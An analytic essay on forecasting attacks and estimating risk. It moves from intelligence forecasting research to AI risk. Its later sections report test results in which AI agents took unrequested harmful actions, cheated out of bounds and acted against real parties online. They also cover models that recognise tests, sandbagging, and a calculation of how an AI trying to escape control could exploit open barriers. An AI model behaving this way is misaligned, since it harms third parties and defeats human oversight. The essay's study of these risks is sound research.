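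Deterrence makes the problem worse. Suppose an analyst says that an attack has a probability of 0.4 if there is no barrier. The director builds one and no attack comes. Perhaps the barrier deterred the group, or perhaps nobody was planning anything and the analyst should have said 0.01. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, list this among the reasons why experts don't learn much from experience: decision makers act to avoid the predicted outcome, and this confuses the feedback. (A forecast that the attacker reads can also change the outcome directly.)

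In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 3,881 judgements in Canadian intelligence reports. They left out the 15 percent that were conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". A defender choosing between defences needs this kind of forecast. If she had many similar sites, she could draw lots to decide which ones get a barrier first, then score the forecasts for sites with and without a barrier, but she can't do this with only one port.

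### "A serious possibility"

Nobody can score a forecast without knowing what probability it expresses. In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate said there was "a serious possibility" that the Soviet Union's satellite states would attack Yugoslavia that year. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the head of the planning staff, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

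Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, so the same sentence could have meant a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. Because there was no invasion, a forecast of 0.2 would have had a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 0.8 a score of 0.64.

Kent's solution was a table that assigned probabilities to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. He had first tried eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence was too poor for such fine distinctions. He also wanted to reserve the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds the analysts couldn't estimate, which is close to reporting a very wide range of probabilities. His opponents, whom he called "poets", kept the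 table out of the published estimates. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, later surveyed how people in intelligence used such words, and found that they largely agreed about "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed a good deal about the rest.

Kent also accepted that the Soviet leaders might not have decided yet, in which case he thought the answer was "literally unknowable". He still gave odds of 65 to 35. Stating a number let his colleagues disagree with it, whether or not there was any physical chance that the undecided leaders would choose to attack.

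### Political experts against equal odds

Brown and Cox's claim that experts do slightly worse than random guessing rests on Tetlock's 2005 book. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects such as economic growth, the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength, and that the expert divided ten points among them. The project ran for almost 20 years.

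The benchmark was a "chimp" that gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third. Collins reports that experts barely did better than the chimp. A magazine review, cited by Brown and Cox and quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise*, says that experts did worse than the chimp on one of Tetlock's two scales. That scale was calibration, which favours a forecaster who always gives equal odds. If the three outcomes are about equally common, she is almost perfectly calibrated without knowing anything.

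Giving three outcomes equal odds is more accurate, on average, than picking one at random and declaring it certain. If we add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, equal odds always score 0.67, while the random guess scores 0 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.33. So experts can do slightly worse than equal odds and still do much better than random guessing.

Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of questions. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) thought that Tetlock had been too hard on the experts, because the questions were difficult and the possible answers were all plausible. Experts got no credit for ruling out absurd answers, such as the economy growing by a million percent. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the general public, did much worse than the experts.

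Simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past predicted more accurately than the experts, and statistical models were more accurate still. Experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. Tetlock did find a difference between "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones. After a surprise, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59 percent of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent.

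Dividing outcomes into detailed scenarios, as event trees do, can inflate experts' probabilities. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1. When he divided the outcomes into scenarios with different election results, referendums and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. Rescaling them to add up to 1 didn't fix the problem, because the foxes' forecasts were then no better than the hedgehogs'. Detailed scenarios seem to make each outcome easier to imagine, so an analyst who asks experts about the branches of a tree should check the totals against their probabilities for the undivided outcomes.

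### The forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's experts were anonymous and had little reason to try hard. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a competition to see how accurate forecasters could become. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes five research teams and a control group answering hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. IARPA tried to choose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10 and 90 percent.

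The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers its first two years, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Tetlock and colleagues report that 86.2 percent of the daily forecasts from the project's best combining methods were on the right side of 50 percent. A forecaster who always says "no" will also be right most of the time if most of the events don't happen. The combined forecasts also beat the simple average of the control group by 60 percent, which is more impressive because both answered the same questions.

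The project randomly assigned people to different conditions, so it could test what improved accuracy. Training in avoiding common biases improved accuracy by about 10 percent, and so did working in teams or prediction markets. Better ways of combining forecasts improved accuracy by about 35 percent over a plain average. These methods push the average further from 0.5, which makes sense when people have different evidence. If several people independently reach 0.7, their combined evidence may justify a higher probability.

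Each year, the project also put its most accurate 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. If they had only been lucky, their results should have got worse the following year, but they didn't. The label and the better teammates may also have helped, though, and Tetlock and colleagues say they still need experiments to separate these effects from talent.

### Intelligence analysts in Canada

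Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts that fifteen analysts made between 2005 and 2011 as part of their job covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts put numbers on their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. One gave a 1 in 10 probability that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. After removing forecasts with no number or no clear outcome, and a few others, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 left.

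The average Brier score was

$$0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.$$

Someone who gave every event the base rate would have scored 0.240. The analysts' forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes (0.182 divided by 0.240), compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's book. Counting the unclear outcomes as partly right raised the analysts' score only to 0.090, and treating words such as "could" and "might" as 50 percent raised it to 0.097.

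The analysts were also *underconfident*, meaning that their probabilities weren't extreme enough. Events they called 75 percent likely happened more often than that.

Tetlock and Mellers replied that the comparison was unfair. Nearly all the Canadian forecasts were for less than a year ahead, while many of those in the book were for five years or more. The Canadians also had to defend their forecasts to their managers. Over half of their forecasts had nearly perfect scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to rate the difficulty, but only after the events, when outcomes tend to look more predictable than they were.

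*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, partly answers this. They collected 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. Forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgements were as accurate as the rest. If the good results came from padding the reports with easy predictions, we would expect the key judgements to be less accurate, although key judgements can be easy too.

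Brown and Cox's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement about experts. It is roughly right about the calibration of Tetlock's experts compared with equal odds, but Canadian analysts making short-term forecasts did far better than either equal odds or guessing. This doesn't refute Brown and Cox's other arguments, because the Canadian forecasts covered a wide range of political events and few of the people involved would have been studying the forecasts to defeat them. Other governments also can't assume that their analysts are as good. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy.

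### Thinking like the other side

Most of these questions mix decisions with elections, prices and accidents. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested forecasts of decisions alone. He became interested in the problem after managers at an electricity company there acted out how its new competitors would behave. The managers found the result so implausible that they ignored it, but it turned out to be right.

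For *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green gave people descriptions of real conflicts, disguised where necessary, and asked them to predict each decision by choosing from a short list. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) brought the number of suitable conflicts to eight. In one, Iraq and Syria were preparing for war in 1975 over water from the Euphrates. Others included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover and a Dutch artists' protest for more public money.

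Some participants just gave their opinion. Others were game theorists, who could use whatever methods they liked. In the third group, students played the people in the conflict and acted it out with each other, and the decision they reached was the forecast. Green and Armstrong also asked specialists in fields such as industrial relations and conflict management. Later, *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Participants thought about how each side saw the conflict but didn't act it out.

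| Method | Conflicts | Forecasts | Average percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 8 | – | 28 |
| Students' opinions | 8 | 354 | 31 |
| Specialists' opinions | 8 | 106 | 32 |
| Game theorists | 8 | 101 | 31 |
| Students thinking about each role | 9 | 107 | 33 |
| Naval postgraduates thinking about each role | 9 | 101 | 31 |
| Students acting out the roles | 8 | 105 | 62 |

Acting out the roles was the only method clearly more accurate than guessing. Its forecasts were more accurate than the game theorists' in all eight conflicts, which would have about a 1 in 256 chance if the two methods were equally good. The acting groups' most common decision was correct in seven conflicts, and the game theorists' most common choice was correct in three. Experience didn't improve the specialists' accuracy. Those with less than five years of it were right 36 percent of the time, and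 those with more were right 29 percent.

Green and Armstrong also asked students to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each decision. These students were right 33 percent of the time, even though the question should have encouraged them to think about base rates. Students who just picked the most likely decision were right equally often.

Green and Armstrong's explanation is that people in a conflict react to each other many times and change as they do so, which is too complicated to follow in one's head. Actors don't have to follow it, because each only has to respond to the last thing somebody did.

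Eight conflicts is a small sample, however many people forecast each one. Green usually wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict was over. He also found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, so he tested game theorists rather than game theory itself. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argued that the biases in the first study favoured game theory, but he isn't a neutral judge, since he had long promoted role-playing and later worked with Green.

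These results are evidence against the idea that an analyst can predict an attacker by imagining herself in his place. They are weaker evidence against adversarial risk analysis, because nobody in these experiments used it. But its supporters can't assume that taking the attacker's viewpoint makes their forecasts accurate, and they have no comparable record of forecasts made with the method.

Acting out the conflict may also work less well for predicting an armed group. In most of the conflicts Green studied, the two sides knew each other and negotiated, but the group may never communicate with the port before it attacks. If the director still tries it, she could have ten teams each play the group and use the share that choose to attack as her starting probability. Green counted only how often the acted decisions were correct, so his results don't show whether such shares are calibrated.

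### Rare attacks

Analysts who are accurate on ordinary questions may not be accurate on rare disasters. The Canadian analysts could choose from only nine probabilities, and the lowest above zero was 0.1, so they could not express the 0.02 that the port's analyst gave to an attack.

Mandel and Barnes also tried to correct the analysts' underconfidence with the formula

$$t = \frac{f^{a}}{f^{a} + (1-f)^{a}},$$

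where $f$ is the original forecast and $t$ the corrected one. The best value of $a$ for their data was 2.2, which turns 0.75 into 0.92 and 0.1 into 0.008. When they rounded the results back to the analysts' scale, the typical gap between forecast and frequency fell from about 13 percentage points to 5. But 0.1 became 0. The director's barrier in the first example was worth building if the probability of attack was above 0.0125, so this correction would tell her not to build it. A correction can work well for 1,514 forecasts on average and still be badly wrong for the few that concern a catastrophe.

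An analyst can have a better Brier score and still give worse advice. Suppose 100 ports each face the director's choice and two of them will be attacked. One analyst gives every port a probability of 0 and scores 0.0200. Another gives every port 0.05 and scores 0.0205, which is slightly worse. Ports that follow the first analyst build no barriers and lose 200 units in total. Ports that follow the second build 100 barriers at a cost of 1 unit each and lose another 40 units in the two attacks, for a total of 140. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point with the example of an analyst whose only error was failing to predict World War III.

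With no past cases to learn from, experts have given very different probabilities for nuclear terrorism. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not if governments carried on as they were. Two years later Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, published a model whose illustrative inputs gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack over a decade. The political scientist John Mueller listed 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome. If it had an even chance of overcoming each one, it would succeed about once in a million attempts.

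The estimates define the event slightly differently, but the differences are much too small to explain the gap. Mueller's figure is extremely sensitive to his inputs. If the group's chance at each obstacle were 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would succeed about once in 87 attempts, some 12,000 times as often. A group that has already got past ten obstacles is probably capable, so its chance at the eleventh should be higher than its chance at the first.

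No such attack happened in the ten years after Allison's forecast. Someone who in 2004 found probabilities of one half and almost zero equally credible should by 2014 have favoured the lower one by only two to one. Allison's forecast was also conditional, and governments did improve the security of nuclear material in those years, so his supporters can say that the warning worked.

### Language models as forecasters

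Since 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute has run ForecastBench, a test that asks people and language models about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the models' training data. In the October 2025 results, superforecasters had an average difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Newer models may already have done so.

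The questions on that test also cover things like the weather and share prices, so a good average isn't direct evidence of accuracy in predicting human decisions. Green's conflicts would test this more directly, but he threw out the answers of anyone who recognized a conflict, and a model may well have been trained on both his descriptions and the outcomes, so they are no longer suitable. A fair test would need new, unresolved conflicts, and enough of them to tell skill from luck.

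## What changes when the agent is an AI system?

AI can add to a risk in two ways. Criminals can use it to attack a port's computers, or an AI system can do something harmful that nobody asked it to do. In the first case, the director still needs a probability for a human choice, but the attackers have a better tool than the attackers in her records had. In the second, she needs a probability for what software will do, and researchers can run the software as many times as their budget allows.

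### Estimating how much AI helps attackers

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, published a method for estimating the risk from misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyber attacks give 560 combinations, so they keep only a few that are realistic, common in the past or likely to get worse with AI.
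2. Break each scenario into four numbers: how many groups attempt the attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of several stages, much as in an event tree.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose a measure of what AI systems can do, such as the hardest task they can solve on a standard test.
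5. Ask experts what each number would be if attackers had a system that could solve a given task but nothing harder.
6. Turn the answers into probability distributions, draw a value from each, multiply the values, and repeat many times.

Suppose 50 groups each attack small firms 20 times a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each successful attack costs the victim \$200,000. The expected loss is 50 × 20 × 0.05 × \$200,000, or \$10 million a year. If AI brings in ten more groups, lets each group attack 25 times a year and raises the success rate to 8 percent, the expected loss becomes 60 × 25 × 0.08 × \$200,000, or \$24 million a year.

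*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. It measured AI ability with two sets of 40 hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Each expert had to estimate about ten numbers at five levels of AI ability, up to 50 estimates in all, then take part in a group discussion and a second round. This was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts.

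### Frequencies and beliefs in the nine risk models

The final figure for each scenario mixes several kinds of number.

| Number | Source | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, successes and losses without AI | Past incidents, with an expert's corrections | Estimated frequencies and averages, with judgement filling the gaps |
| AI ability | Running systems on test tasks | A measured success rate |
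| The same numbers with AI | Nine people, for one scenario | Degrees of belief about frequencies and averages |
| The same numbers with AI | Claude in five roles, for eight scenarios | Simulated opinions, which one expert checked for implausible values |

The frequencies in the first row are less reliable than those for pumps. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims may hide successful attacks or never notice them. To test whether a reviewer would simply accept the figures, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert. He objected to all three. That is reassuring, but the test involved only one expert, and smaller errors would be harder to spot.

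The spread of the simulated results shows how uncertain the experts are about the *expected* yearly loss, but it leaves out the random variation in actual losses from year to year. If an attack that costs \$10 billion happens once in ten years on average, the expected loss is \$1 billion a year, yet most years will have no loss. So a 90 percent probability that the expected loss is above \$1 billion doesn't mean a 90 percent probability of losing that much next year.

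In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 raised the expected loss. It fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way, and they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. The second reason is an artefact of the method. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the simulation uses a distribution with mean

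$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. A baseline with values of 1, 10 and 100 has a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of only 5 to 20, the mean falls to about 12. The expert thinks AI makes things worse, and the calculation reports an improvement.

In the ransomware scenario with human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because the method multiplies these numbers together, the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the one calculated from the simulated experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also predict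 that ransomware groups will carry out noticeably more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data once AI systems can solve all the BountyBench tasks, a prediction that could at least be checked.

### Do the attackers adapt?

The modelled attackers can adapt to AI but not to defenders. An expert who thinks that better tools will tempt more people into crime can raise the number of groups. But the method holds defences fixed, which Murray and colleagues justify by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. If firms respond by improving their backups, somebody has to change the inputs by hand. The models also can't derive displacement, because when a group moves from attacking small firms to attacking large ones, nothing in the method removes it from the small-firm scenario.

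The method also ignores any link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people. Suppose an expert thinks that either 40 or 80 groups will make one attempt each, and that the success rate will be either 4 or 12 percent, with the two values equally likely in each case. If the number of groups and the success rate are independent, the expected number of successes is 60 × 0.08 = 4.8. If the higher success rate always occurs with the larger number of groups, it is (40 × 0.04 + 80 × 0.12)/2 = 5.6.

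The estimates may also soon be out of date. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI systems had broken into its most heavily defended simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no system released in 2026 would manage it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. SaferAI's models partly allow for such progress by including estimates for systems that can solve every test task, but those estimates were guesses about abilities that nobody had yet seen.

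Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence about the thirteenth attempt on the same network. The rule for failing pumps gives that attempt a 13/14, or 93 percent, probability of success. The record is much weaker evidence about attacks on a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists differences that AISI pointed out: nobody was watching the network and responding, the systems' safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave the systems a better starting position than intended. The result is also evidence only about vulnerability, not about how many criminals will try.

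### An agent that researchers can run again

Researchers can return an AI system to nearly the same state and let it decide again, which they can't do with an armed group's leaders. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. So researchers can run the same system repeatedly with the same instructions in the same simulated surroundings, resetting everything between runs, and count how often it does something harmful. As with the guard commander's die, the set-up fixes the chance of harmful action, and researchers can estimate that chance from the frequency.

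AISI tested three OpenAI systems in simulations in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested harmful actions in 29.2 percent of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and the still earlier GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour.

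These are frequencies, and anyone with the same systems and simulation could check them. They still need some interpretation, because a count of zero doesn't prove that the chance is zero. If GPT-5.5 had completed 50 harmless runs, the pump rule would still give harm on the next run a probability of 1/52, or about 2 percent.

Each figure also depends on the situation in which the system was tested. Astra often asked for permission before it acted, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor might have said no. When AISI tests whether systems sabotage safety research, some tests start clean and others start with the sabotage already under way. An analyst who used the second kind to predict sabotage in real use would also need to know how often a system reaches that point on its own.

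Researchers can count only what they detect. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every system that AISI examined in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat by doing something out of bounds to reach its goal. Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. AISI checks the records by hand and believes it missed no cheating in its published results. If reviewers had missed a fifth of the attempts, Sol's real rate would be nearly 16 percent.

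### Carrying a frequency over to real use

The same two systems came out in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaves more as people want it to. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation based on OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73 in 54,218 tasks.

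Both results can be right, because they describe different situations. This is the reference class problem again, and a company choosing between the systems has to decide which tests its own work resembles. Suppose a share $w$ of its tasks is like AISI's simulation and the rest are like OpenAI's. If it treats a flag and a completed attack as equally bad, the harmful actions per task are roughly

$$0.292w + 0.00063(1-w) \quad \text{for Astra,}$$
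$$0.063w + 0.00135(1-w) \quad \text{for Sol.}$$

Astra is the safer choice only if $w$ is below about 1 in 320. The company has no measured frequency for $w$, so its decision depends on a degree of belief, even though every other number comes from a test.

An accident showed that AI agents can take unsanctioned action outside simulations. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several systems, and in 10 of those runs (8 percent) an agent took such action against real people or organizations on the live internet. The 8 percent isn't the rate for any one system. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol, with its safeguards against misuse disabled, for the other two. The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the agents were still working on a test and could have taken what they found online for part of it.

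A frequency can also become inaccurate when a company releases a new version. In AISI's simulation, the rate went from zero to 6.3 percent to 29.2 percent across three systems from the same company, so Sol's record would have been a poor guide to Astra. Copies of one system, unlike thousands of burglars, share the same flaws, so their actions may not average out, and an unfamiliar situation could trigger the same flaw in many of them at once.

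### When the system can tell a test from real use

To apply a frequency measured in tests to real use, the analyst has to judge that test runs and real tasks are exchangeable. That judgement fails if the system can tell them apart and behaves differently. *Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

Suppose a system recognizes a test with probability $r$ and then behaves well, but otherwise acts harmfully with probability $h$. The frequency that researchers measure is

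$$f = (1-r)h.$$

If researchers measure an $f$ of 6 percent and the system recognizes half of the tests, $h$ is 12 percent. If it recognizes 90 percent of them, $h$ is 60 percent. If it recognizes them all, researchers will measure zero whatever $h$ is. Running more tests gives a more precise value for $f$, but doesn't determine $r$ and $h$ separately.

A long record of harmless tests can therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After 1,000 harmless test runs, the rule for failing pumps gives a probability of 1/1,002 that the next run is harmful. But the analyst might start out 95 percent sure that the system is harmless everywhere, and give the other 5 percent to the possibility that it is harmless only in tests and would act harmfully in one real task out of five. All 1,000 tests would be harmless under either possibility, so the results don't change these probabilities. Her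 probability of harm on the first real task is still 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent, about ten times the figure from the pump rule.

A simulation can also make attacks seem more likely than they would be in real use. A system that suspects its surroundings are fake may attack because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

There is evidence that this matters for current systems, but not of how much. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results, because Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its surroundings weren't real. In some runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the reply to its request for permission was probably automatic. This shows that it could notice something artificial, though real workplaces also send automatic replies. OpenAI also mentions evaluation awareness as a limitation of its tests. Neither result therefore gives a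 rate that can be used directly in a risk model for deployment, and the result with fewer harmful actions isn't necessarily the more reassuring one.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the uncertainty about AI to lack of knowledge. Developers don't design a system's inner workings piece by piece, so they can't predict its behaviour from a blueprint the way an engineer might predict a pump's. Touzet and colleagues think watching a system in a laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about what it will do elsewhere.

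The problem also affects estimates of misuse. A system might deliberately do badly on a test of its hacking ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. SaferAI's method ties its estimates of AI's effect to such tests, so one hidden ability would make the estimates from all nine models too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that, in a fuller model, the probability that tests miss abilities in this way would matter more than any other number.

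### Treating an AI system's choices like failing valves

A preprint from June 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, puts the probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 percent. It lists six threats, gives each a starting probability, and multiplies this by the probabilities that two or three barriers fail. One threat is a system that only pretends to share its makers' aims. It has a starting probability of 0.2, and its barriers are training the system to accept correction, monitoring it, and other methods of giving it the right aims. They fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, so the threat contributes

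$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.027.$$

The total is the sum over the six threats. A simulation that varies the inputs gives a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

None of these inputs is a measured frequency of losing control, and many are loose readings of other people's opinions. For example, the 0.6 probability that a sealed-off computer environment fails to contain an AI system rests partly on role-playing games in which one person tried to persuade another, who played the guard, to let them out. The interval is narrow because each input varies independently within a modest range, so high and low values tend to cancel, not because anyone knows the answer to within two percentage points. Lohn's separate figures for evidence and ignorance would make this uncertainty more obvious.

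The preprint also misreads one of its results. It gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale and takes this as a sign that the damage would be limited if people did lose control. But its formula has already multiplied that score by the 12.8 percent probability of losing control. Without this factor, the score is about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six different consequences.

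The assumption that barriers fail independently has a much larger effect on the main figure. It might be reasonable for three valves from different factories, but an AI system that is good enough at deception to pass its training may well fool the monitors too. If the barriers against each threat fail together as often as their separate probabilities allow, the probability that they all fail equals the probability that the strongest one fails. The same inputs then give a total of about 38 percent instead of 12.8 percent.

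An agent can look for gaps in the barriers, but even that calculation treats the system as running into them by accident. One of the six threats is human misuse, which leaves five paths for the system itself. Suppose a system is already trying to escape control and can use any of the five. By the preprint's figures, if it picks one at random, it gets past all the barriers about 13 percent of the time. If it can find out beforehand which barriers are down, it needs only one open path, and the probability that at least one is open is 49 percent, assuming the paths are independent.

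Brown and Cox found the same mistake in terrorism models that ignored the attacker's research. An analyst could correct it here in the same way, by assigning probabilities to what the AI system can find out about its barriers.
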